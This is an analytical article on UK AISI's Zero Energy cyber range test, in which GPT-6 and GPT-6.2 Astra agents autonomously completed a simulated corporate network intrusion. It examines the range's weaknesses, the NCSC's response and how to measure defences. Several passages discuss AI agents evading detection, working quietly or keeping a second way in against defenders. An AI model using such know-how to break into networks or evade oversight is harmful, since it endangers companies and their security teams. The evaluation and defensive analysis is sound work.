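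The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably still holds if all three models attacked the same version of the network. Sol would then have had the same extra access and still failed, so the fault alone did not make the range easy. But an agent may have to notice that the router accepts such connections before it can use them. If Sol never noticed, part of the gap between the models would come from how well they spotted one mistake in the router's settings.

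Real companies also make mistakes like this and miss them in their own reviews. An attacker who exploits a badly configured router has still compromised the company. The fault makes the range a more realistic test of whether AI agents can find unintended gaps in a carefully designed network. It is a bigger problem when the aim is to test whether the intended defences are strong enough, because some of them were not working.

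### Other ways in which the range was easier

AISI had turned off Windows's virtualization-based security protections, including Credential Guard. These keep login secrets in a sealed-off part of the machine's memory, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't easily steal them. The protections did not work well on the range because Windows was already running inside a simulated computer, and they need to add another layer of simulation inside it.

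Credential Guard matters here because attackers often move between hosts by reusing stolen credentials. If it had been on, an agent might have needed a different route, more time or a previously unknown flaw. But it might have made little difference if most of the credentials the agent used came from sources that Credential Guard doesn't protect. AISI could settle this by checking whether each successful run depended on credentials that Credential Guard would have protected. If only 2 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs did, the missing protection would barely affect the conclusion.

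The software on the range also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests in November. If a run relied on a flaw that a later update fixed, its result would apply only to companies that hadn't installed that update. Many real networks are at least two months behind on some machines, so the range is still realistic, though less secure than a fully updated one. AISI could install the later updates and run the test again.

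The network was also small. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI notes is unusual because most organisations rely on outside cloud services to manage accounts and security. It had no real users, and no old systems that a company had forgotten or could not afford to replace. A real company may be easier to attack in those respects, because users can be deceived and old systems offer extra ways in. But a bigger network also has more false leads. On RangeBench, adding hosts that played no part in the attack lowered completion rates by around 10 percentage points.

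The safeguards disabled for the test would limit who could use the model for an attack, but not its ability to carry one out. A user of the public version would first have to get past OpenAI's filters and monitoring, then find a way into the target and avoid or outpace its security team. AISI names all of these as barriers to real-world use.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these caveats, AISI considers the findings a conservative estimate of the two models' capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It thinks the models might do better with an improved scaffold, more tokens or a person steering them. The test also did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. AISI argues that the new behaviour suggests abilities beyond what the test brought out.

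The caveats and the word "floor" can both be right because they concern different quantities. A better scaffold would increase what the model can do on any network, while working firewalls and a security team would reduce its chance of success against a particular company. GPT-6.2 Astra already completed Zero Energy in 100% of its attempts, so a better set-up could only make those attacks faster or cheaper, though it could also let the model succeed on harder networks. The result does not set a minimum for its success rate against real companies.

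The argument from new behaviour is the weakest of AISI's reasons. If a model does something its testers had never seen, they have reason to suspect that their tests miss other abilities too, but they can't tell from this how large those abilities are or whether they would matter in an attack. The argument from scaffolds and budgets is better supported, because better scaffolds and larger token budgets have both raised scores substantially in other tests.

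According to Constantin, AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Zero Energy is one simulated network with some of its protections missing. Results on it are reasonable supporting evidence, especially that the models can work without human help, but they can't establish that a model would succeed on many real systems.

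Irregular's FrontierCyber is closer to OpenAI's definition because it uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded on 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, well below its perfect record on Zero Energy. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that Astra still fails often against real products.

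### What the NCSC infers

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, responded to the results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

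According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Finishing a hardened range is good evidence that an agent could break into an ordinary company if the range is harder in the relevant respects. A company whose administrators log in from their everyday computers and whose internal traffic is unencrypted gives an intruder opportunities that Zero Energy did not. The evidence is weaker when the real network is different rather than easier. An agent that can take over three Active Directory forests may still need other skills if the company's accounts are with a cloud provider. A company with average defences but a good monitoring team could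 also be a harder target than Zero Energy.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show that it is reliable on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other hardened networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. If the model could defeat only 1 in 20 comparably hardened networks, and AISI had built one at random, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing it succeed in nearly every run. A few runs on each of ten differently designed networks would reduce this uncertainty, but more runs on Zero Energy would not help much.

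Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra launched in mid-November, so that would mean March to May. The safeguards around the Astra models would then offer less protection, because the developer of an open model can't withdraw access or monitor use once people have downloaded it. The date is uncertain because AISI warned in July, when it compared open and closed models, that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

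The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also recommends removing unnecessary internet access, fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and monitoring continuously. Haigh acknowledged none of this advice is new. The advice also protects against human attackers, so his case for urgency does not depend on the contested parts of the result.

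### What an active defence can change

According to Diario TI, Haigh expects that defenders can detect attacks like those on Zero Energy, but detection helps only if they react in time. Zero Energy did not test whether they would, because its endpoint protection worked automatically but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity, locked an account or disconnected a host.

The published times show roughly how fast a security team would have to respond. Suppose an agent sets off a serious alert two hours into its attack, and the attack ends when the team isolates the affected hosts. A team that takes three hours would finish at hour 5, just before GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run reached the objective. If the team leaves the alert until the next morning and isolates the hosts 14 hours after it, the attack would end at hour 16. By then, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have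 succeeded, but at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would still be in progress.

The two models have the same completion rate on Zero Energy, yet the faster one could be considerably more dangerous to a company whose defenders respond slowly. The calculation leaves out a lot. The agents started further inside the network than AISI intended, so a full attack would take longer and give defenders more time. An attacker could also use a faster connection to the model, and an agent that expected defenders to respond might work more quietly or set up a second way back in.

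Evaluators can measure a defence's effect in several ways. *Detection* is the share of attacks that are detected, and how early. *Delay* is the extra time or tokens the agent needs because of the defence. *Prevention* is the fall in the share of attacks that succeed. A defence can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a monitoring tool might raise an alert in every run but prevent no attacks because nobody reads the alerts.

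A token limit can make a defence that only delays an attack appear to prevent it. Suppose a defence increases the tokens needed for a successful attack by 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would then need about 110 million tokens instead of 73 million. With a limit of 100 million, the evaluator would record a failure and might credit the defence with stopping the attack. An attacker who paid for another 10 million tokens would succeed. A claim of prevention is convincing only if the completion rate stays low when the budget rises.

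The defences on AgentCyberRange repeatedly detected the agents but caused only short delays. To measure prevention, the evaluators would need to compare the same agent's completion rates on the same networks with the defences on and off.

Booz Allen scored how far each model advanced on a defended Windows network. The score can show where an attack stopped, but the evaluator also needs to test the model without the defences to know whether the defences stopped it. Irregular's separate challenges on evading detection are short and self-contained, so they test whether a model has the skill but not whether it stays hidden for the 15 hours of a long attack.

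Live human defenders would make the test more realistic, but they are expensive and hard to keep constant. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take each defender about 185 hours. The defenders would also learn the agent's habits, so the twelfth run would be a harder test than the first. An AI defender can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, but the score would then depend on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. Fixed rules, such as disconnecting any host that triggers a serious alert, are cheaper and easier to repeat, but an agent may learn to work around them.

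Even without a defender, evaluators could record when each alert would have reached a security team, and readers could then apply their own company's response time to the results. This method would probably overstate how often a more careful attacker gets caught, because the agents would behave as if nobody were watching.

### A range solved at first use

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because the range was new and private, the models were unlikely to have seen solutions in their training data.

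The Astra models have already reached the ceiling on Zero Energy, so their completion rates can't show which of them is better or whether a future model improves on both. Time and cost still distinguish them, as GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less per successful run. AISI could also lower the token limit until the models begin to fail again, as it does with its narrow tasks. Neither method would show whether a model could break into a better-defended network.

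GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, never finished the range, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did. A single range with a yes-or-no objective gives little warning of such a sudden change. If an attack depends on a few hard discoveries, a model that can't make all of them scores zero, while a slightly better model may succeed in almost every run. Milestones, such as the first working credentials or control of each forest, would have shown whether Sol got close.

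A range takes five months to build, which makes the ceiling problem worse. AISI's July results implied that time horizons on narrow tasks were doubling every 40 to 91 days, depending on the token limit. At those rates, they would grow 3-fold to 14-fold in that time. A range that no model could finish when work began could therefore be too easy by the time it is ready. Horizons on narrow tasks do not convert directly into results on ranges, but progress has also outpaced AISI's forecasts, even though AISI raised them repeatedly during 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare.

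Designers could respond by building ranges from parts they can strengthen separately. For instance, they could keep Zero Energy's three forests and add a cloud service or a responding defender once models master the current version. This would also show which addition makes the attack harder. Tests on real products, such as FrontierCyber, stay difficult without any work by the evaluator because vendors keep fixing flaws. But a lower score next year might reflect better software rather than a worse model.

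### Separate starts outside and inside

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. An agent that starts outside must gain initial access before completing the rest of the attack, while one that starts inside is assumed to have access already, for example through an employee's compromised computer.

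Testing both shows separately how often an agent gets in from outside and how often it completes the attack once inside, which a single completion rate would combine. An agent that gets in on 20% of its runs and completes the attack on 90% of those has an overall completion rate of 18%. So does an agent that gets in on 90% of its runs and completes the attack on 20% of those. But a company would need to strengthen its outer defences against the first agent and its internal defences against the second.

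Starting agents inside the network also lets evaluators learn about the later stages when few agents get in from outside. If agents have a 20% chance of gaining initial access, ten outside runs would be expected to produce only two attempts at the internal network, compared with ten from the same number of inside runs.

Multiplying the two rates may still give the wrong success rate for a complete attack. An agent that breaks in might arrive on a different host from the one AISI chooses for the inside start, with fewer privileges or with useful knowledge from the first stage. It will also have used part of its token budget, and on a monitored network it may already have set off an alert. The outside runs therefore need enough tokens for both stages. Otherwise, a low completion rate could mean that the agents used most of their budget getting in.
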